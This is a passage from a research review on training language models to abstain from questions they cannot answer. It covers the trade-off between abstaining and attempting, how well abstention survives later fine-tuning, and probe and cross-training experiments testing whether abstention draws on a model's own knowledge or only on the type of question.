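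Newer tests also find that training models to abstain does more to make them cautious than to help them judge which questions they can answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer using retrieved documents, including two Qwen2.5 models trained with Trust-Align, a method for improving abstention. Correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3% in the 3B model and from 57.0% to 89.7% in the 7B model, but the models attempted only 43.6% and 42.7% of the answerable questions, respectively. The study concludes that such training moves models along the existing trade-off between attempting and abstaining rather than improving the trade-off itself. *Stick to What You Know* found a similar trade-off with Recall Rewrite.

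*Abstain-R1* did better in the same comparison. With its own prompt format, it abstained correctly on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. Its developers used reinforcement learning and report that it also abstains on questions about subjects outside its training, such as obscure ones about Carnatic music.

Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee transfer, though. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed that instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, a failure that tests with the instruction would not have shown. The model had probably learned to abstain only when it saw the instruction.

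### Survival under later fine-tuning

Models that have learned to abstain can easily lose that ability when developers later teach them new facts. Shen and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts eliminated abstention. They also tried a form of R-Tuning as a light safeguard. With it, human-judged abstention rates were 0% to 2.1% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 5.2% to 18.9% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, depending on the dataset. These results were little better than those with LoRA, and sometimes worse.

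Experience replay mixes other data into the training to prevent forgetting. It preserved far more, between 49% and 81%, but SEAT kept at least 95%.

These experiments don't test a model that learned to abstain through R-Tuning and then went through ordinary SFT. A direct test would run the two stages in that order and measure both refusal rates after each. It should include a second stage that teaches a task without new facts, because Shen and colleagues' data discourages abstention about as strongly as training data can.

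### Own knowledge or kinds of question

A model trained to say "I don't know" could rely on some internal sign of whether it can recall the answer. Or it could learn that certain questions, such as those about minor footballers, tend to go with "I don't know" in the training data. Both would raise its scores on similar questions, but only the first would keep working when a question's wording is a poor guide to whether the model can recall the answer.

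R-Tuning's labels do not rule out the second explanation. Zhang and colleagues also gave the training questions to GPT-3.5, and in 13 of 15 comparisons its answers varied more on the questions that a LLaMA model had failed. The "unsure" label therefore partly marks questions that are hard for models in general. Yang and colleagues' hardest test has a similar weakness. It asks who wrote each of 1,000 scientific papers from 2023, always in the same words, and the Multisample model declined to answer 86.2% of the questions. A model that had learned to decline every question about who wrote a paper would do at least as well. Adding famous older papers to the test would identify such a model, because it would decline those questions too.

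In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for information in a model's activations about whether it will answer correctly that other models' activations lack. They trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a given model would answer it correctly. One probe read that model's activations, and the others read different models' activations on the same question.

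On the full test sets, probes of a model's own activations mostly predicted whether it would answer correctly no better than probes of another model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so signals that predicted one model's success predicted another's almost as well. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) likewise attributes much of such probes' success to features of the question.

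Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage grew in the later layers, as one would expect if it came from retrieving a stored fact. There was no advantage in mathematics. So models do have a modest amount of private information about which facts they can recall.

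A cross-training experiment could test whether a model uses this information when it abstains. Researchers would label a set of questions by whether model A can answer them, then train both A and another model, B, on those labels, so that both get the same evidence about which kinds of question A fails. They would then test both models on new questions that only one of them can answer. B should predict A's failures as well as A does if A learned only to recognise kinds of question, but A should do better if it uses its own knowledge.

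*Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran this comparison for a different skill, predicting how a model's own answers would change if the prompt changed. It trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct each on data about itself and on data about the other. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own, so the study found no sign of private access. The result might differ for abstention on factual questions, where Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage.

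Another approach is to change what the model has learned instead of changing the questions. Researchers could take a model that has been trained to abstain, train it further on documents about half of a group of obscure people, and then ask it the same questions about everyone in the group. If its abstention depends on what it has learned, it should begin to answer questions about the people in the documents and keep declining the rest, whereas a model that abstains based on the kind of question would treat both halves alike. The comparison is needed because further training could weaken abstention in general, as it did in Shen and colleagues' experiments.
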